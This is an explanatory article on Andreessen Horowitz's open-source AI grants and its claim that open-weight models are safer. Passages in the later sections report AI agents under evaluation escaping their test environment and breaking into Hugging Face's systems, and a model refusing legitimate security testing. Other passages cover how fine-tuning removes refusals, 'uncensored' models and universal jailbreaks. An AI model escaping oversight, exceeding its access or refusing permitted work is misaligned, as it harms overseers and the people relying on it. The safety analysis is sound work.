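# Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 Open Source AI Grants and its claim that open models are safer

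## What did Andreessen Horowitz fund, and how did people respond?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) uses its Open Source AI Grants to give money to independent developers of artificial intelligence that anyone may download and change. The firm normally buys shares in companies and profits if they grow, but it takes no shares in return for these grants. The program began on 30 August 2023 with eight recipients, and the firm added more groups in December 2023 and June 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009. By January 2026 it managed $90 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *Andreessen Horowitz*, with investments ranging from business software to cryptocurrency and health care.

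The program attracted attention because one of the first eight recipients made models that seldom refuse a request, and because the announcement came during an argument over whether the most capable AI models should be public.

### Open and closed models

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people use the model through an app or a paid interface. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machine and modify it. Andreessen Horowitz usually calls such models, and the software around them, "open source". Stricter definitions of open-source AI also require the training code and information about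 the training data.

A developer first trains a base model on a vast amount of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage but unreliable at following instructions. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller dataset to change how it behaves. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on example requests and answers. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It is part of alignment, the developers' term for the wider effort to make a model behave as people intend.

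All of these stages adjust the same weights, so someone who has them can fine-tune the model again and weaken its refusals at a small fraction of what the original training cost. The developer of a closed model can also filter requests on its own servers and cut off a user who abuses the service, but it can't do either for a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

### Mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and companies and universities soon released their own language models. Much of the independent work built on the Llama models from Meta, Facebook's parent company. "We wouldn't be here without Meta," says a speaker in a podcast transcript on Podchaser, who then describes how a Stanford group trained a small model, Alpaca, on text written by a larger one. In March 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built a chatbot, Vicuna, from Llama and trained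 it partly on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Their site had millions of visitors within two weeks, according to Balkansky and Reeder's *Building the Future*, an account from the rival venture firm Sequoia Capital. In August, The Batch's *GPU Shortage, Affordable Robodog, Humanizing Large Language Models, China's Open LLMs* (2023) described a growing variety of language models as open source "or close to it".

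Governments were considering controls on AI in the same months. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models. The British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety for the autumn. A licensing rule could have heavily burdened open models, since developers cannot recall weights they have published.

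### The announcement and the first eight grants

Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) explained the firm's reasons in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*. They wrote that open models had begun to rival closed ones, and that hundreds of small teams and individuals were making open models more useful and easier to run. These people often lacked the resources to finish or maintain their projects. Volunteer software has always had this problem, but AI makes it worse because even fine-tuning takes a lot of time on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), and larger models need more.

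The firm gave the money outright rather than through a SAFE note, a common startup contract that entitles an investor to shares later. Bornstein and Radovanovic said that recipients could continue their work "without the pressure to generate financial returns". They did not state the program's total funding or the amount of any single grant.

Andreessen Horowitz's announcement praises openness for giving people access and knowledge. The firm wrote that the projects "help provide a more robust and comprehensive understanding of the technology", and it counted research on the security of language models among the useful work under way. It also listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the projects that advance the field, without discussing misuse. The announcement does not claim that open models are safer than closed ones. Marc Andreessen made that claim in his own writing the same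 year, chiefly in his statement to the US Senate.

Clark, in *Import AI 339*, an issue of the newsletter that Jack Clark writes on AI research and policy, reproduced the firm's short description of each of the eight projects. Three of them help people run models that already exist:

- Tom Jobbins, who publishes as TheBloke, compresses models so that they fit on home computers. His profile on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, gives the technique as quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. TheBloke, in *OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B GPTQ*, credited the firm's grant and offered versions of one model at six levels of compression, from 2 bits to 8.
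- The pseudonymous developer oobabooga writes text-generation-webui, a program that puts a chat window in front of a model running on the user's own machine. In text-generation-webui's *Acknowledge a16z support*, a change to the project's front page, oobabooga thanked the firm for a grant in August 2023 that would leave more time for the work.
- The Berkeley team behind vLLM, which thanked the firm the same month, makes software for serving a model to many people at once. A model holds intermediate results in memory for every conversation in progress, and these soon fill a GPU. Woosuk Kwon and Zhuohan Li adapted a method from operating systems, which divide memory into small pages and hand them out as programs need them.

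Four more projects made models or training data. One developer was fine-tuning models for particular industries, and another was producing a new series of general fine-tuned models. The other two worked with synthetic data, in which a large model generates thousands of example questions and answers to train a smaller one. This is far cheaper than paying people to write the examples. Teknium, another pseudonymous developer in this group, thanked the firm for sponsorship and access to computing. The eighth grant went to Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, for fine-tuning "uncensored" models, his term for models that rarely refuse requests.

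The recipients' work could be used together. Teknium trained OpenHermes 2.5, TheBloke compressed it, and a user could then load the compressed model into a program such as oobabooga's and chat with it offline. This let a person with one decent graphics card and no training in machine learning run a modified model at home.

### The 404 Media test and Hartford's reply

Some early coverage was short and friendly, such as The Decoder's *Open source AI projects get a much-needed boost with new grant program*. About a week after the announcement, 404 Media published a critical story, *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. Its reporter ran two of Hartford's models on his own computer, using oobabooga's interface, and compared them with ChatGPT. He asked about self-harm, the persecution of minorities, and race and intelligence. ChatGPT refused these requests, while Hartford's models answered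 most of them. One of the models, Dolphin, began some replies with a warning or an objection and rejected the premise of the question about race.

A few questions from one reporter showed that the models would answer where ChatGPT would not. The test did not establish how often the models comply or whether the answers gave anyone an ability they lacked before. Hartford said the firm's money had gone to Dolphin, his open version of Microsoft's Orca model, so the Dolphin results are more relevant to the firm than those for the other model tested, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, which he developed separately.

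Hartford told 404 Media that the firm paid for the computing Dolphin needed and had "no control of the project". He said its only condition was that it could decide, when Dolphin was released, whether he should thank it publicly. It also planned a dinner for the recipients, "in hopes that some startup ideas may spark". By his account, the firm did not direct what Dolphin would or would not answer. But it chose the project, and its own one-line description of the grant included the word "uncensored".

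Hartford argued that alignment should be left to whoever runs a service, not "baked into" the model that the service builds on. He said the base model already contains the information, so he was only separating the ability to follow instructions from rules about which instructions to follow, which other developers combine. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could then each add their own rules. He held that no single alignment is correct for everyone, and that OpenAI would have no special right to impose one even if it existed. Earlier in 2023, he had written that a model on a person's computer should do what the owner wants, as the owner's car and kitchen knife do.

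This argument works best for organizations. A charity that offers a chatbot to the public has reasons to add rules, because it has legal duties and a reputation to protect. A private person who downloads the model is both the provider and the user, and may add none, as in the reporter's test. Hartford's argument from ownership also covers private users, but it is about who should decide and does not address harm to other people.

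404 Media raised concerns about closed models as well as open ones. Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI training data at the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin, told the reporter that open datasets have bad content but that "at least we know more" about them, whereas OpenAI's data is hidden and probably worse. The reporter agreed that outsiders cannot properly assess ChatGPT's bias. He also compared uncensored models to downloadable blueprints for 3D-printed guns and concluded that nobody, including Andreessen Horowitz, knew what would happen as they spread.

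### Jack Clark's reading

Clark was more interested in the politics of the grants than in any one model's answers. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its main models closed, and he described a "culture war" within AI between people who look for safety in some form of central control and people who think the best route to safety is to spread models and tools widely. He wrote that Andreessen Horowitz clearly saw itself in the second camp, and that the grants would help it present itself as on the side of the "little guy" in coming debates about power over AI.

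Clark had a commercial interest in that dispute, and he named his own company among those that had opted for proprietary systems. His account of the political use of the grants is still plausible, because a firm gets a more sympathetic hearing when it speaks for volunteers and students than when it speaks for its investments. Bornstein and Radovanovic made no argument about safety in the announcement, so Clark went beyond it by supplying one from the wider debate.

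### The second and third batches

Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) wrote in *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* that the firm's December 2023 batch focused on tools for training, hosting and evaluating language models and on AI for images and video, to complement the fine-tuning projects from August. *Boosting Open Source AI*, a rewrite of the firm's post, and Best of AI's *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* list the same seven recipients.

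The third batch came eighteen months later. In *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) described the batch's purpose as understanding what the most advanced models can do and "testing their boundaries". It appears to be the latest batch as of December 2026.

| Batch | Recipient | Work |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Common Crawl | A public archive of web pages, used as training text |
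| | Axolotl (Wing Lian) | Software for fine-tuning |
| | SkyPilot | Running AI jobs across several cloud providers |
| | LMSys (Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang, Ying Sheng) | The Vicuna model, and Chatbot Arena, where users compare models |
| | LLaVA (Haotian Liu) | A model that handles images as well as text |
| | Deforum (Huemin) | AI animation |
| | Lucidrains | Open versions of influential AI models |
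| June 2025 | SGLang (Ying Sheng, Lianmin Zheng) | Serving models quickly to many users |
| | Ostris (Jaret Burkett) | Training image models on consumer hardware |
| | Open WebUI (Timothy Jaeryang Baek) | A self-hosted interface that works offline |
| | SWE-Bench and SWE-Agent (John Yang, Carlos E. Jimenez, Alexander Wettig) | Testing and building AI programmers on real software faults |
| | ARC Prize (Greg Kamradt) | Reasoning tests that resist memorization |
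| | Andy Ayrey | A semi-autonomous AI agent, truth_terminal |
| | Pliny | Prompts that probe the limits of AI systems |
| | Janus | Experiments on AI "consciousness and capability" |

No recipient in either later batch had the stated purpose of removing refusals from a model, as Hartford did. The 2025 group includes people who study how models behave, including closed ones. Pliny is best known for publishing prompts that lead commercial models to ignore their safety training, which exposes weaknesses to the developer and to everyone else at once. The two benchmarks measure how capable a model is, which reveals little about whether it is safe. SWE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix bugs that programmers had reported in public code.

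### What became of the projects

vLLM grew furthest. By 2024 its team was paying about $10 for each automated test of a change to the code, across many kinds of GPU, and Balkansky and Reeder report that grants and donations could not keep up. Sequoia gave the team a fellowship that year, also without conditions, and both firms appear among the cash donors in vLLM's *Sponsors*. In January 2026 the project's leaders founded a company, Inferact. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed led a first investment of $150 million that valued it at $800 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026).

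Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026), in *Investing in Inferact*, wrote that vLLM was running on more than 400,000 GPUs at any given moment, and that the firm's first open-source AI grant had gone to its team. The grant gave the firm no claim on Inferact, the company later formed to commercialize vLLM, but it began a relationship. The firm also hosted the project's first public meeting, and two and a half years later it was a lead investor in Inferact. SGLang, from the 2025 batch, also became a company, RadixArk. TechCrunch's *Inference startup Inferact lands $150M to commercialize vLLM* reported that RadixArk was valued at $400 million in a round led by another firm, Accel.

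Other projects stayed closer to their origins. oobabooga was still updating text-generation-webui in March 2026, when about 46,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked it, by the count in ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. Teknium's Hermes models continued at Nous Research, a group that trains open models. Nous Research described Hermes 4 as "neutrally aligned" and "unencumbered by censorship". Andreessen Horowitz kept promoting such work after its grants had moved to other things. The firm's introduction to the podcast episode *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024) counts the "guardrail-free" Hermes family among Nous Research's successes.

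## Why did the firm say that open models are safer?

Marc Andreessen first defended open-source AI at length in June 2023, on the grounds of competition and access. In an October statement to the US Senate, he claimed that open models are safer, and his firm soon repeated the claim to President Biden and the British House of Lords. The argument came from open-source software, where it has a good record, but it applies only partly to AI models. To apply it more broadly, the firm relied on a false statement about AI research.

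### The June 2023 essay

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) responded to five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, widen inequality and help bad people do bad things. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, while AI has no such history. In his view, AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, has no goals, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also called the fear unscientific, saying that believers offer no testable hypothesis and cannot explain how anyone would recognize the danger as it approached.

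Andreessen's demand for a test was fair. His argument from biology is weaker, since a program can pursue an objective without being alive. A chess program picks moves that beat its opponent without wanting to win. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI have in mind a capable system that pursues the wrong objective, and he did not address that case.

To explain who wants AI regulation, Andreessen used an economists' account of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers gained from it because it closed their legal competitors. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are people who truly fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more in a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open source. He thought the bootleggers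 usually win, and gave the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example. Congress passed it to rein in banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks then grew much larger.

In response to the fear that AI will harm society, Marc Andreessen compared it with social media. He conceded that every platform has to restrict some content, such as child pornography or incitement to violence. But once a system for restricting speech exists, he argued, governments and activists keep extending it, and he expected efforts to align AI with human values to expand in the same way. The firm's August 2023 grant for models that rarely refuse requests fits this view closely.

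Andreessen accepted only the fear about misuse. He wrote that there was "no question" that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. But he thought it was too late to stop AI from spreading, because anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, and good open-source versions were already multiplying. Only a world government that watched every computer could stop the spread, he argued. He wanted the police to enforce existing law, since hacking, theft and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he wanted defenders to use AI themselves. For example, he recommended countering faked videos with systems that let people cryptographically sign real ones.

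Andreessen brings up open source in three places in the essay. He describes it as a competitor that a cartel would shut out, cites it as evidence that nobody can now stop the spread of AI, and asks in his closing plan for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He argues in the plan that open models compete with companies and are available to everyone. Even an open model that loses to commercial ones, he writes, is "a boon to students all over the world". He did predict that a world full of AI would be "much safer" than the present one, but he was writing about defensive uses of AI in general, which closed models can also serve.

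His dismissal of extinction risk still matters to the case for openness. If no AI can ever act against people on its own, the only danger in publishing a model's weights is that people will misuse them, and he had already proposed law enforcement and defensive AI as the response to misuse.

### Replies to the essay

Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay. He doubted that AI would kill everyone, and he agreed that people can use any technology for good or ill. But he questioned whether people control AI as fully as Andreessen said. Chatbots had generated fake court decisions and kept describing them as real, though nobody had designed them to do so. Jacobs also followed a link that Andreessen gave as evidence that universities pay people to attack AI, and found a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who had reported many benefits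 along with some causes for concern.

Jacobs asked who would build the defenses, given Andreessen's hostility to government interference. Under Andreessen's plan, governments would build them with private companies. But he gave no reason to think that defenders would gain more than attackers from models that both can download, and a safety argument for openness needs such a reason.

Other replies concerned Andreessen's motives. Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen gets richer as AI succeeds. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, said his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and had found a new story after the crash. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Ben Thompson said he seldom interviewed venture capitalists because they tend to "talk their book", or promote their own investments. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other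 guests were no purer. He said he tried to avoid naming particular companies because his firm is a regulated investment adviser. He also said that people in technology "have a responsibility to explain ourselves".

Andreessen's firm clearly has an interest in light regulation, which would count against him by his own account of bootleggers. But he also wrote in the essay that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits, which applies to his own arguments too.

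### The claim to the Senate

In a written statement to the AI Insight Forum on 24 October 2023, Andreessen argued outright that open-source AI is safer. The forum was a series of meetings at which US senators heard from executives, researchers and critics about possible AI laws. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the safety passage almost word for word in his own statement to the forum on 6 December. The two men had been making the case together since the summer. Ten days after the essay appeared, Andreessen and Casado (2023) discussed in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* why the free market should decide the future of AI.

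*Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) lists "Decreased Safety & Security" first among the harms that would follow from restricting open source, before regulatory capture and damage to academic research. Casado argued that publishing code works like peer review in practice, even though it might seem to help attackers: "Thousands, if not millions, of eyes pore over each line". He said that the community therefore finds and repairs flaws quickly, while flaws in a closed product can stay hidden for a long time and leave its customers at risk. He concluded that open scrutiny "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary".

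The change in audience probably explains part of the change in argument. Senators were considering rules for AI, and people who wanted to restrict open models gave safety as the reason. A defense based on students and competition doesn't address safety, but if openness itself makes AI safer, restricting open models would make it less safe.

### Many eyes, source code and weights

The many-eyes argument is that if enough people look at a program, someone will find each bug easy to spot and fix. Programmers have used this argument for decades, and Eric Raymond, an open-source advocate, popularized it in the late 1990s.

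Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, is a good test of the argument. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, and anyone could read its code, yet the faulty lines were public for about two years before researchers reported them in 2014. The delay is understandable because no one was obliged to check the code. The developers released a corrected version on the day the flaw became public, and website owners around the world installed it.

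Suppose instead that a tester finds a phrasing that gets dangerous instructions out of an open-weight model. The tester cannot trace the fault to a single line, as in source code, because no single number in the weights corresponds to it. The developer has to train the model further, which may change its behavior elsewhere. Even after the developer publishes the new version, everyone who downloaded the old one still has it.

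The owner of a website also wants the repair, because the flaw exposes the site to attackers. But someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has every reason to keep the old version, and may have fine-tuned it to remove any refusals it had. Even a perfect repair published within the hour would therefore miss the users who pose the most risk.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has raised this objection. An op-ed from the firm, first published in The Wall Street Journal, quoted him as warning that after the release of an open model "bad actors can potentially repurpose it for harmful ends", and grouped him with other executives whose companies wanted stronger regulation. Google has a commercial interest in the question, but that doesn't affect whether a developer can take back a file.

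Casado's comparison with peer review has a related weakness. Referees usually read a paper before publication, when the journal can still reject it, but outsiders examine an open model after its release, when it is too late to withdraw it.

The argument does hold for the software around a model, such as vLLM, which is ordinary source code whose maintainers can fix security flaws in the usual way. It also holds reasonably well for faults that harm the user, such as a model writing insecure code, because that user will want the better version. Casado's phrase "open source code models" does not distinguish the program from the weights.

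### What outsiders can do with the weights

A better argument for openness than having many people look for flaws is that outsiders can study a model's internals. Through a closed interface, they can send text to the model and read the reply. With the weights, they can also record its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing each word, and change them to see how that affects the answer.

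Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an experiment of this kind in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. In late 2024, many models said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated the mistake in a small version of Meta's open Llama 3.1. Its researchers had already found which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside the model, and had used another AI to summarize the results in English. When they asked the model to compare the two numbers, some of the strongest activity was at positions associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

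Nobody outside the developer could have done this through a chat window. The developer of a closed model can run the same experiment privately, but outsiders then have to trust its report. Researchers can also learn something about closed models by studying open ones, which are built similarly. Groups with no stake in the firm's investments have argued for openness partly on these grounds. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), drawing on a joint letter from civil society groups and academics, told the US Commerce Department that with less openness "critical safety issues may be left under-addressed".

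This is a good reason to give researchers access to weights, but less clearly a reason to release them to everyone, since a developer could let selected outsiders run such experiments on its own machines. Supporters of open release can answer that the developer would then choose its own critics, and might never select small groups like Transluce.

### The claim that researchers had opened the black box

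The first objection to the many-eyes argument would mostly disappear if people could read weights as they read code. Casado told the Senate that this had happened. Advocates of AI safety rules often point to the "blackbox" nature of AI models, he wrote, but recent advances "have now solved this problem, ensuring the integrity of open source code models". He did not name the advances. The rest of his safety passage depended on this claim, because nothing else connected inspecting source code to inspecting a model. Andreessen had told the Senate the same thing in October.

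The next version went to the White House. At the end of October, Biden signed an executive order on AI, about 20,000 words long, that touched on open models in several places. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called it "good news on paper" but warned that much depended on the details. Investors were more alarmed. Press Herald reported that venture capitalists and open-source supporters suspected the largest AI companies of welcoming regulation to keep out new competitors.

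Within days the firm had organized a letter to the president. McNamara (2023), an engineer who says he signed it, summarized its case in *Open Source AI*: the order's definitions were too broad, people can find and reduce the flaws of open AI in public, and closed models often lack oversight. The other signatories included Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen later interviewed Andreessen at one of the firm's events, and they discussed why open source matters to national security (*Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, Conversations with Tyler).

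The letter worded the claim slightly differently: "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm used the same sentence in its evidence to a House of Lords committee, according to If Anyone Builds It. The committee was examining large language models and had called for evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Much of the text in a16z's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* also matches Casado's statement, with the countries changed. Casado wrote of America's place as a "technological beacon", and the evidence described the United Kingdom the same way. The firm's habit of reusing text probably explains why both governments received the same incorrect sentence.

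Researchers objected publicly, including Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal parts. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher known for his work in the same field, gave the usual view in 2024 when he wrote that "we don’t understand how neural networks work". In February 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten said of the Lords evidence that no AI researcher would support the claim, and that the firm either did not understand the basics of its field or was lying to Parliament. Scene Wiki's *A16Z* preserves the passage.

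Carmack's explanation suggests a third possibility, carelessness. He said that he "hadn’t proofread" the letter, and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don’t care much about that issue". If Anyone Builds It reports that Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim was untrue, but does not quote him. Its authors knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. They firmly oppose Andreessen's position on AI risk, but Carmack's admission is in his own words and he was on the firm's side.

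The signatories may have been careless, but that is a weaker excuse for the firm, which presented the claim to senators, a president and a parliamentary committee as a reason not to regulate.

Without the false sentence, the comparison with source code fails because people cannot yet read the models they are supposed to inspect. The case for outside experiments still holds, and is arguably stronger, because independent researchers have more to find out when models are poorly understood. But this lack of understanding also means that a developer cannot look inside a model before release and confirm that it is safe to publish.

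### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic made progress by using a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of a very small language model into features that people could often name. In May 2024 they did the same with a much larger model. Finding a feature that responds to a topic still falls well short of explaining why the model gave a particular answer, and critics objected that the researchers had not yet shown that the method was better than simpler ways of correcting a model.

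In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) surveyed the field's unsolved problems. Its co-authors, including Nanda, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for faster work on interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

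*The Black Box Myth*, an article in Tech Policy Press, points out that developers do know in general terms how a language model works. It responds to text by producing similar text, which explains much of the behavior that looks mysterious. But developers can't explain how the connected neurons inside it produce a given result, and the article accepts that Amodei was right about that.

Yudkowsky applauded the Transluce demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He and his co-author make a rough guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to what the largest problems in AI require. As of 2026, researchers weigh evidence from interpretability alongside tests of a model's behavior and monitoring after release, but interpretability cannot show that a model is safe.

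## Does the evidence show that open models are safer?

The evidence supports only part of the firm's claim. Access to weights has helped outside researchers find and fix safety problems, and it makes users less dependent on a few companies. But people can defeat the safeguards in open models more easily than those in closed ones, and by late 2026 attackers were using open models. No one yet knows how much harm those attackers would have managed without them.

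Andreessen and Casado treated safety as a single quality. Safety is easier to test as four questions: whether outsiders find more flaws in open models, whether safeguards hold after release, whether a release adds to misuse, and whether closed models concentrate too much power, or too much risk of a shared failure, in a few firms. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### What outsiders can find

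Transluce's work on the 9.11 mistake was a small example of research that needs the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious fault in circuit breaking, a protection that scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up. Training a protected model further on ordinary encyclopedia text soon disabled the protection. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore disable it by accident, and a tester with only a chat window could not have discovered this weakness.

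Openness also lets people test a model without the developer's cooperation. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking ability of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without using the developers' own services. Developers regularly retire closed models, which prevents other researchers from repeating an experiment, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Safety filters can also block legitimate work, such as a simulation of human behavior that has to include toxic speech.

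In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Defensive work can look much like an attack, so a closed model may refuse to help with it. The safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently.

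Some safety research requires more than a model's weights. To trace a bias to its source, for example, researchers need the training data, which developers of open models seldom publish in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases, and none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

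Outsiders also find flaws in closed models. When FAR.AI, a nonprofit, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects. xAI and Google can fix such flaws for every user at once, so extra research on open models doesn't necessarily leave the open models people use with fewer flaws.

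### Do the safeguards hold?

Anyone with a model's weights can modify it to remove its safety training. O'Brien and colleagues quote a passage from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the passage, open weights let researchers around the world address flaws in models that most of them could never afford to build, but after release there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of the copies.

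O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Safety training teaches a model not to output what it has learned, but the knowledge is still there, and an attacker may be able to recover it. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to train the model on it first.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using biology relevant to weapons as their test case. Software first checked each document against a list of technical terms and passed about 92% of them straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and let the harmless ones through. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

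The researchers then tested the models on facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer on the existing multiple-choice test gave 46% correct, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them.

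The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the biology that had been filtered out. Earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps.

The filtered models still did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defense withstood further training and supplied text together. The researchers noted that a person who can find such a passage may gain little from the model. Their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attack would require.

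In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot used a similar approach on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts lowered the score by about a tenth, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which probably makes it harder to filter out than specialized biology.

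Tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, found weak safeguards. CAISI, the AI testing center at the US standards agency, reported that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models tested. But GLM-5.2 appeared better than other Chinese open models at resisting jailbreaks and attempts by outsiders to take control of it while it worked. In SaferAI's tests, it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

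These results reflect the developer's choices as well as how the model was released. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and it could have trained the model to refuse more. Other companies now offer safeguards that run outside the model, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, which screens text and images against written rules. However, someone running a private copy of a model can leave Shieldstral out.

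### Does a release add to misuse?

A criminal who used an open model might have managed just as well without it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. In their framework, researchers first identify the threat and who would carry it out, then establish how much of that risk already exists and what defenses are in place, and only then judge whether open models add to it. They also state their assumptions and consider how easily defenders could adapt. For example, an email filter may catch a convincing scam email written by an open model just as it would catch one written by a person.

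Kapoor and colleagues examined seven misuse studies and found that six left out part of this analysis. Their own preliminary findings varied with the type of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use AI too, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and there were already victims.

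The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, also used marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that Biden's executive order had called for. That July, NTIA concluded that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights", as quoted in Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare responses in case they grew.

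NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open models at the time, but it did not conclude that they are safer. It wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also said it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models.

Those models now exist. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It linked the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers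 illicitly sell access to models that run on someone else's servers.

Attackers were therefore using open models, but they had also got past the controls on hosted ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI had mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The finding shows that open models were misused, but not how many attackers would have turned to resold access without them.

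Open models may make hacking cheaper, which would matter to an attacker who tries thousands of targets. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.
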